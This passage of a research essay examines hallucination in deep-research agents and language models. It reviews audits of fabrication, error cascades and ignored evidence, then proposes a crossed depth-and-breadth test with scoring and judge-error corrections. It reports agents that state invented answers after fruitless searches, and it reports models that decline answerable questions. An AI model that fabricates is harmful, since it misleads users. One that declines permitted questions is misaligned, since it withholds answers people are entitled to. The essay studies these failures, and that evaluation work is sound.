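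Zhan and colleagues describe Gemini and Grok as overconfident, Qwen and Salesforce as overcautious, and OpenAI and Perplexity as the only two that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The counts don't support this for Perplexity, which declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones, while Qwen did the reverse.

The low accuracy is partly a result of the selection. The agents are also older than the leading models of late 2026, which correctly answer around 90% of the full set of BrowseComp questions. But the results show that an agent can search for a long time, find nothing and still state an answer, even when the user wants only one answer.

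### Open-ended reports against single answers

Zhan and colleagues compare the two halves of the benchmark. Single-answer tasks led to more fabrication, more unused evidence and more flawed actions than open-ended ones, and their hallucinations were more severe on most measures. The exception was misattribution, which was higher in open-ended tasks. The researchers attribute this to the many citations in a long report. They discuss the direction of these differences but not their size.

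Their explanation is that a BrowseComp question sets conditions that only one answer can satisfy, so an agent that can't find a piece of evidence soon has trouble answering. In a report, the agent can write about what it did find, and readers may never notice what is missing. Models writing long answers from memory can similarly choose what to include.

The comparison counts against the common claim, because agents fabricated a larger share of their claims when they searched for a single answer. However, the result is weaker evidence about depth and breadth than it first appears:

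- Half of the single-answer questions have no answer, which gives agents more occasion to invent one. The comparison combines them with the answerable questions.
- The researchers selected the worst runs from each source, and the difference between extreme cases may not match the difference between typical ones.
- A question with a single answer isn't always deep, and the open-ended requests don't all demand many items.
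- Because misattribution requires a citation, it is bound to be rarer when the final answer is a name.

Fabrication and misattribution also move in opposite directions, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of task has the higher share of unsupported claims overall. A lower fabrication rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer fabrications, since a run that ends in a long report may contain more claims.

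The agents did better on economics and medicine than on geography and the environment, which was among the hardest subjects on nearly every measure. The researchers started with few candidate tasks in that subject and kept 75% of them. Because the subject affects the results, a fair comparison of deep and broad tasks would need the same subjects in both groups.

### Whether early errors cause later ones

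Zhan and colleagues emphasise a "domino effect", in which an early false claim leads to others. They trace it by linking each false claim to any later false claim it implies and to any action that relies on it. Only the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce agents show enough of their work to be traced this way. The researchers divided each run into three equal stages and looked at source errors, which are errors that lead to later ones. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of source errors came in the first stage. Salesforce's agent was more stable early on and made over 40% of its errors in the last stage.

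Cascades can matter so much even though fewer than 2% of actions rely on an earlier false claim, because that percentage is a share of all actions, most of which are sound, and leaves out false claims that lead only to other false claims. For example, an agent could repeat one invented fact in every summary without planning a search around it. The figure is about 1.7% for Gemini, the agent that the paper singles out for this problem. The 57% describes where source errors occur, and doesn't show how common cascades are.

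A small share of faulty actions can also do a lot of damage. If 1.7% of actions rely on a false claim, a run of 60 actions would contain about one. If that action picks the wrong person to investigate, the remaining searches may all be about that person.

Still, the timing is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because early errors have more time to lead to others. Suppose that errors occur evenly throughout a run, and that each error has the same small chance of leading to any later one. About 56% of source errors would then fall in the first third, 33% in the second and 11% in the last. The figure for Gemini and OpenAI is "more than 57%", so it doesn't clearly show that these agents make more mistakes at the start. Salesforce's late errors are harder to explain this way.

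A link between an early false claim and a later one doesn't prove that the first caused the second. Two false claims can resemble each other because the agent misread the same page twice. A stronger test would be to correct the early claim, let the agent continue, and check whether the later errors disappear.

*Explore Before Committing* (2026) also provides evidence that early choices matter in single-answer tasks. It labels each failed run by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures began during exploration, often before the agent had settled on a reliable direction. The paper also compared the search queries from five independent attempts at each question. The queries stayed relatively similar through the third round on FRAMES and GAIA, but not on BrowseComp, where several directions can look plausible for longer. An agent can fail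 this way, by searching in the wrong place, without stating anything untrue.

An agent can make an early error and still answer correctly, so a correct answer doesn't mean that its steps were sound. In the case studies of *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), some agents picked a wrong candidate early and kept it through later checks. Some reached the correct answer through evidence that didn't support it, and others searched in the right area but considered too few candidates. In one run, the agent worked from an incomplete set of fruits and concluded without support that there were no bananas. The incomplete set is a coverage error in a task with a single answer, so an agent can fail at breadth even on a question that looks deep.

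### Evidence that agents find late or only once

Zhan and colleagues also examined which of the retrieved passages an agent used. They group passages with similar content, rank the groups by relevance to the user's request, and count a group as used if any of its passages supports a claim. Each ignored group adds a penalty of

S × N / R

where S is the number of passages in the group, R is its rank, and N is the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent did use. Suppose there are four groups, and the agent uses the second and fourth. If the first has three passages and the third has one, the penalties are 3 × 2/1 = 6 and 1 × 1/3 = 0.33. Ignoring the top two groups instead would have been the worst case, with a penalty of 8 if the second group has two passages. The score is the actual penalty divided by the worst one, or 0.79.

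As the runs went on, agents used fewer passages, and the scores for unused evidence were highest in the last stage, even though the later searches returned more relevant pages. The researchers call this an anchor effect and suggest that agents may stop attending to new material once early findings have filled their context. Manus explains its threshold in a similar way, but here the crowded context leads to omissions. The audit doesn't show that it also leads to fabrication.

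At least part of the pattern may not be a fault, because an agent may find the main facts early and use later searches to confirm them or rule out alternatives. When it is looking for a single answer, it should discard most of the pages that look relevant. The score is the same whether the agent overlooked a page or read it and rightly rejected it.

Agents also tended to ignore information that few passages repeated. The groups of passages that Gemini used averaged 4.0 passages, while those it ignored averaged 2.5. For Grok and Salesforce, the scores for unused evidence rose with the number of different groups. The researchers conclude that agents treat repetition as a sign of importance and have trouble with varied material.

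Part of the difference in size follows from the definition, because a larger group has more chances to count as used. If an agent used each passage with a 20% probability, regardless of content, it would use 20% of groups with one passage and 59% of groups with four. Some preference for repetition is also sensible, since a claim found on several independent pages is often more reliable than one that appears once.

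The habit would hurt a survey, though, because a good list has to include little-known papers, and such a paper may appear on only one of the pages an agent retrieves. If agents do overlook such items, their answers to broad tasks should leave out things the user needs even when the search has found them. The low recall on WideSearch is consistent with this.

### How reliably auditors can locate an error

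To find out why single-answer runs failed, Zhan and colleagues had a language model pick the earliest error that led to the wrong answer. For most agents, the usual cause was a fabrication in an intermediate summary: the agent drew a conclusion that its pages didn't support. When a run contained no earlier false claims or flawed actions, Salesforce's agent tended to decline to answer, while the commercial agents often invented an answer at the end.

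*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the step responsible for a wrong answer is difficult to identify. It examined 693 runs by seven kinds of agent, which averaged 7.6 steps and covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, assistant tasks and the use of software tools. In 443 of the runs, the agent reached a plausible but wrong answer. Human annotators compared each of these with a worked solution and marked the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right. They initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time and settled the rest through discussion.

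Liu and colleagues then asked 13 language models to find the same steps. With the whole run in one prompt, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 41.1% of cases. GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read the run one step at a time. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate, and the five commercial models found only 11.6% of them on average.

The models also did worse on longer runs. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Liu and colleagues suggest that additional text hides the error. A longer run also offers more steps to choose from, so a random guess would be right less often. We can't infer from this drop in accuracy whether the agents hallucinated more as the runs got longer. The share of wrong answers in AgentHallu doesn't show this either, because the researchers chose the runs to make a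 difficult test.

These results make the root causes identified in DeepHalluBench less certain. Its judge had an easier task than the models in AgentHallu, because it was told that the answer was wrong and given a list of the errors the audit had found. AgentHallu also excluded runs on which four model judges fully agreed, which made its test harder. But research runs can be much longer than 7.6 steps, and a mistake in the list of errors can mislead the judge.

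Checking claims is easier than finding their origin, but the results still depend on the checker. *DeepFact* (2026) examines claims in finished research reports and publishes a rationale for each label so that others can challenge it. On these claims, its own checker was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an older automatic fact-checker, and 14.3 points more accurate than one adapted from the research agent GPTResearcher. Two auditors could therefore get very different hallucination rates from the same report. The rates of 22% for Gemini and 32% for Salesforce are comparable because they come from the same checker, but any difference between these rates and those from another audit would partly reflect the change of checker.

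## How to test depth and breadth separately

No published experiment seems to vary depth and breadth independently over the same real facts. Several come close, and their results suggest what such an experiment would have to control.

Roberts, Han and Albanie (2024), in *Needle Threading*, tested combinations of depth and breadth on invented data. They filled each prompt with pairs of random 32-character strings, a "key" and a "value". Some values were also the key of another pair, which linked those pairs into chains. 17 models had to report the value at the end of each chain they were asked about. Depth was the number of steps in a chain, from 2 to 10, and breadth was the number of chains each prompt asked about, from 2 to 5.

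Longer chains lowered accuracy, while additional chains made little difference. In related tests, GPT-4o found ten unrelated values with at least 75% accuracy in prompts of about 214,000 characters, the longest it accepted. When following a single chain of five steps, it reached 75% only in prompts of up to about 7,000 characters. These results contradict the common claim, but the models date from 2024, and the prompts didn't encourage them to reason step by step. Following several chains at once became much harder when sentences about fictional Roman events replaced the strings. The tests measured only accuracy, so a missing value counted the same as an invented one.

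In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) varied only breadth. They chose tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each task alone, then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them in one prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points with 10 tasks per prompt. Accuracy also fell on most of the other datasets, but not on the two that require little reasoning, one of which consists of factual questions with one-word answers.

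The models whose reasoning Li and colleagues could inspect had thought less about each task. If T(k) is the number of thinking tokens a model spends on a task in a prompt with k tasks, then approximately

T(k)/T(1) = k^m

with a median m of −0.54. In a prompt of ten, each task therefore gets about 29% of the thinking it would get alone. All tasks lost roughly the same share, and those that needed the most thinking suffered most. Breadth may thus do more harm when the items are also deep, which separate tests of depth and breadth would miss. However, reasoning length is only a rough indication of depth.

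The result for short factual questions seems to conflict with the experiment by ul Islam and colleagues, in which models were less accurate when they answered five questions together. Both results could be right if grouping questions mainly hurts recall of facts that a model barely knows, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that the model reliably solved. A good test should therefore include facts of every difficulty.

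DeepWideSearch includes 135 WideSearch tasks in which a riddle replaces the subject's name. Running the same agents on the original versions would show the effect of added depth at constant breadth, but Lan and colleagues do not report this comparison in their main results.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, also varied "depth" and "breadth". They found that models trained to write out proofs did relatively well on broad, shallow sets of logic problems and badly on narrow, deep ones. But they use "breadth" to mean the variety of problems in a set. Each problem has one true-or-false answer, so the result gives no evidence about long lists.

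### Building the crossed design

The test starts with a pool of facts that have short answers, such as birth years. Bang and colleagues estimated rarity by sorting Wikipedia pages into ten levels based on how central each page is in the site's network of links, a stand-in for how often its content appears in training data. The same method with five levels is enough here. Suppose the pool has 1,800 facts in 30 blocks of 60, with 12 facts from each level in every block.

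To vary breadth, the researcher takes a block of facts and asks for each one alone, then in lists of 5, 20 and 60. Every list has the same mix of common and rare facts, so longer lists don't contain rarer facts, and the order is random, so no fact always comes last. The researcher starts a new session for each prompt.

To vary depth, the researcher asks for the same facts at the end of chains of 2, 4 and 8 steps. "In what year was Marie Curie born?" takes one step, and "In what year was Irène Joliot-Curie's mother born?" takes two. A question asking for the birth year of Hélène Langevin-Joliot's father's wife's mother has four steps as written, but a model can skip one because Langevin-Joliot's father's wife is her own mother.

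Such shortcuts are common in existing tests. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) examined tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. In two of the datasets, nearly nine in ten of the solved tasks had a depth of 1, meaning a model could issue every command at once without reading any output. Models still took an average of 16 turns in one of those datasets. For questions that rely on a chain of facts, a simple check is to delete the starting name from the question. If the model still answers correctly, it doesn't need the whole chain.

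The researcher should build each chain from easy facts and also ask about each fact separately. Otherwise, a longer chain could fail just because it contains a harder fact. Each item in a list needs its own chain, with no facts shared between items. If several cars had the same carmaker, for example, one mistake about that carmaker could make several answers wrong.

Crossing four breadths with four depths gives 16 conditions, and every fact appears in all of them. Each block takes 76 prompts per depth, so the whole test takes 9,120 prompts per model. In 2025, Lan and colleagues' agents in the WebSailor framework cost $0.36 to $1.40 per question. At those prices, the test would cost roughly $3,300 to $12,800 per model. It should cover several models, because Li and colleagues found that different models mostly failed on different tasks.

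Finding 1,800 real facts with clean chains of eight steps would be difficult. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by generating fictional people with relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies, and a short article about each person. A program writes questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" and derives every correct answer. No model can have memorised the answers, and the answer key is complete. A complete key is rarely possible for a literature review.

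The test needs real facts for closed-book answers and invented ones for search, because an invented world can't be used to measure how well a model recalls common and rare facts from training. The invented world also allows open lists, such as everyone whose hobby is birdwatching, where the model has to find the members itself. A prompt that names all sixty items removes that work, which is often the hardest part of a broad task.

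### Which comparison isolates each cause

Even when the facts are the same, a list of 60 items produces more text than a single question, leaves less effort for each item and may create pressure to fill every row. Separate versions of the test, called arms, can control for these differences one at a time.

In the first arm, the model copies supplied passages between its answers, which makes a list of five items as long as a list of 60 without adding items to look up. The second arm has a fixed search budget of, for example, three searches per item. Without a fixed budget, agents can differ widely in how much they search. In the WebSailor tests by Lan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 23 searches per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged fewer than five. In a third arm, the instructions allow the model to leave rows blank.

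Controlling how much a model thinks about each item within one answer is harder, but the researcher can ask the questions one at a time and limit each to the number of tokens the model spent per item in the long list. Li and colleagues set limits of this kind on a small Qwen3 model. Accuracy generally fell even more than when they grouped the tasks, and again fell most on tasks that needed long reasoning.

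Researchers can also account for length after the runs, by comparing those with prompts of similar length. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, the average score fell from 83.4% at depth 1 to 23.1% at depth 8, while the typical prompt more than doubled in length. Among runs with similar prompt lengths, scores still fell by 32 to 58 points, so length alone can't explain the drop. Setting the length in advance gives better evidence, since a run may become long because it went wrong.

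| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Common and rare facts, each asked alone | The effect of rarity |
| The same fact alone and in a list of 60 | The combined effect of everything else that the list changes |
| A list of five with and without copied text | The effect of more text |
| A list of five with copied text and an equally long list of 60 | The effect of more items |
| A list of 60 with free and with fixed searching | The effect of spreading searches too thinly |
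| A list of 60 with and without permission to leave blanks | The pressure to complete a list |
| A whole chain and its links asked separately | Whether steps become harder, or errors get corrected, within a chain |

In the comparison of equally long lists, both arms should have the same number of searches and thinking tokens per item. Otherwise, the effect of more items would include the effect of less searching and thinking per item.

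### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the share of items that a model gets right, gets wrong or leaves blank in four of the 16 conditions.

| Invented results | Right | Wrong | Blank | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, alone | 90% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| One step, list of 60 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 9% |
| Eight steps, alone | 60% | 25% | 15% | 29% |
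| Eight steps, list of 60 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 57% |

For one-step facts, accuracy falls by 10 points when the model gets a list of 60 questions instead of a single one, but 8 of those points come from questions it leaves blank. Depth does much more harm, adding 19 points of wrong answers even when the model handles one item at a time.

The chain itself may not be making the steps harder. If the model gets each of the seven links right 95% of the time when asked separately, and the final fact 90% of the time, it should answer 63% of the full chains correctly, assuming errors are independent. The hypothetical result of 60% is close to that.

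If the effects of depth and breadth added up, 27% of the items in the last row would be wrong. The actual figure is 40%, so each increases the other's effect. Someone who used the model only for lists of deep items would see it fail on long lists and might blame breadth, although it handles long lists of simple facts fairly well. Researchers should decide in advance whether to add the effects or multiply them, because the size of the interaction depends on this choice.

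### Scoring omissions and fabrications separately

Suppose two models receive the same 60 questions. One answers 30 and gets them all right. The other answers all 60 and gets 40 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Guessing model | 40 | 20 | 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The two models have identical F1 scores and success rates of zero, although one never states a falsehood and the other states 20. The results should therefore include precision, recall, abstention and success rate for each condition. They should also separate rows marked "not known" from rows that are absent, because a user can see a "not known" but may not notice a missing row.

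The success rate falls as lists get longer even when the per-item error rate is constant, so a lower success rate on longer lists doesn't show that breadth has made the model less reliable.

For open lists, it also helps to score separately how well the model finds the items. Lan and colleagues do this with column F1, which covers only the columns that identify each row. Claude Sonnet 4 in WebSailor identified the hidden subject of a table 71% of the time, but its column F1 was only 42%, so it often got the subject right without finding the right rows.

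A single score can also subtract L points for each wrong answer, a penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the question. With L = 1, the cautious model scores 30 and the guessing model scores 20. With L = 0.5, they tie at 30, and any smaller penalty favours guessing. No value of L suits everyone, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong concert venue, so the results should include the raw counts to let readers apply their own penalty.

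### Questions that have no answer

If a model answers every question, we can't tell whether it would recognise one it can't answer. Bang and colleagues tested this by asking models about things that don't exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica" and a printer from the "JetPrintIMIO" brand. The table shows how often four models answered these questions and how often they declined ordinary factual ones.

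| Model | Declined questions that have an answer | Answered questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 86% |

Llama 3.1 405B did very well on questions about invented things, but it also declined more than half of the questions about real things. Claude 3 Haiku declined about as many questions about real things and still accepted 40% of the invented ones, so declining often doesn't guarantee that a model declines the right questions.

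The crossed design could include one unanswerable item in every 20, so a list of 60 would contain three, a list of 20 would contain one, and a quarter of the lists of five would contain one. The share has to be the same at every length, or longer lists would offer more or fewer chances per item to invent an answer. In a chain, the impossible step, such as naming the brother of someone who has none, can come early or late. An early one would show whether a model stops or invents a brother and builds the rest of the chain on him.

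### Correcting for the judge's errors

A program can grade birth years by exact comparison, but the answer key may contain mistakes. Bang and colleagues generated theirs with a language model, and 2.8% of the answers they checked were wrong. A perfect model would appear to hallucinate on those questions. Gong and colleagues avoid this by deriving their answers with a logic program. They also generate the articles from templates, because Llama 3.3 70B made factual errors when it wrote them.

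Grading longer answers usually requires a language model as a judge. Suppose that 1% of claims are false, and that the judge flags 90% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 90 of the 100 false ones and 198 of the 9,900 true ones. The measured rate is 288 in 10,000, or 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged claims are true.

These errors also shrink the measured differences between conditions. If the true rate rises from 1% to 10%, the rate measured by the same judge rises from 2.9% to 10.8%, so a tenfold increase looks less than fourfold.

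Let π be the true rate, m the measured rate, c the share of false claims that the judge catches and f the share of true claims that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the fact that the flagged claims consist of caught falsehoods and false alarms:

m = cπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (m − f)/(c − f)

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same formula, which dates to Rogan and Gladen (1978). It recommends estimating c and f from claims that people have also labelled.

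The estimate of f must be very precise when hallucinations are rare. If the judge flags 2% of 5,000 claims that people have labeled true, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 1.6% to 2.4%. Even if the other figures are known exactly, the corrected hallucination rate could be from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. On a set labelled for calibration, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. A fact-checker with the same error rates would report a hallucination rate of 4.0% when the true rate was 1%. With only 94 dissimilar pairs to estimate it from, the false-alarm rate could be anything from about 0.7% to 9%, so correcting the measured rate for these errors would be nearly useless when hallucinations are rare.

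The accuracy of automated fact-checkers for long reports also varies with the kind of claim, as in DeepHalluBench, and from one checker to another, as in the DeepFact comparison. The choice of checker can therefore matter more than the effect under study. A high rate of agreement with people, such as that of WideSearch's grader, isn't enough to make the correction, because if 1% of claims are false, a judge that approves every claim still agrees with people 99% of the time.

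*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. With c = 60% and f = 50%, for example, an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. The paper also considers an alternative, which starts from the error rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = h + λ(m − m′)

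Here h is the rate that people found in the sample, m′ is the judge's rate for the same sample, and λ controls how much weight the judge gets. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels.

c and f may also vary between conditions. A judge that often fails to find support for obscure facts would create an apparent effect of rarity, and one that makes more mistakes on long answers would create an apparent effect of breadth. The researcher therefore needs human labels for short and long lists, and for common and rare facts.

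When errors are rare, it can be more efficient to have people recheck every claim the judge flagged. In the example, they would review 288 claims and find that 90 of them are false. They would then check a random sample of the other 9,712 to estimate how many false claims the judge missed.

### How many claims are enough

A thousand claims from ten reports provide less information than a thousand claims from a thousand reports. If an agent misreads the request or relies on a bad source, many claims in the same report may be wrong together. A standard formula for the loss of information is

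1 + (b − 1)r

where b is the number of claims per report and r is the correlation between errors in the same report. With 50 reports of 100 claims each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 10.9. The 5,000 claims are then worth only about 460 independent ones, and the usual margin of error would be less than a third of what it should be.

Resampling whole reports gives a confidence interval without having to estimate r. A computer draws 50 reports at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and calculates the error rate. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled 82 papers 10,000 times, and also varied the judge's error rates in each round to reflect the uncertainty in those rates. The crossed design requires resampling whole blocks of 60 facts, because all the lists made from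 a block contain the same facts.

Even without clustering, a researcher needs about 2,300 claims in each of two separate samples to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 1% and 2%. The crossed design may need fewer because the same facts appear in both conditions, but 30 blocks are still better suited to detecting differences of several percentage points.

A sample without errors doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent claims is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An error-free sample of 300 claims is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and an error-free list of 60 with a rate of up to about 5%. These limits are higher if errors tend to occur together.
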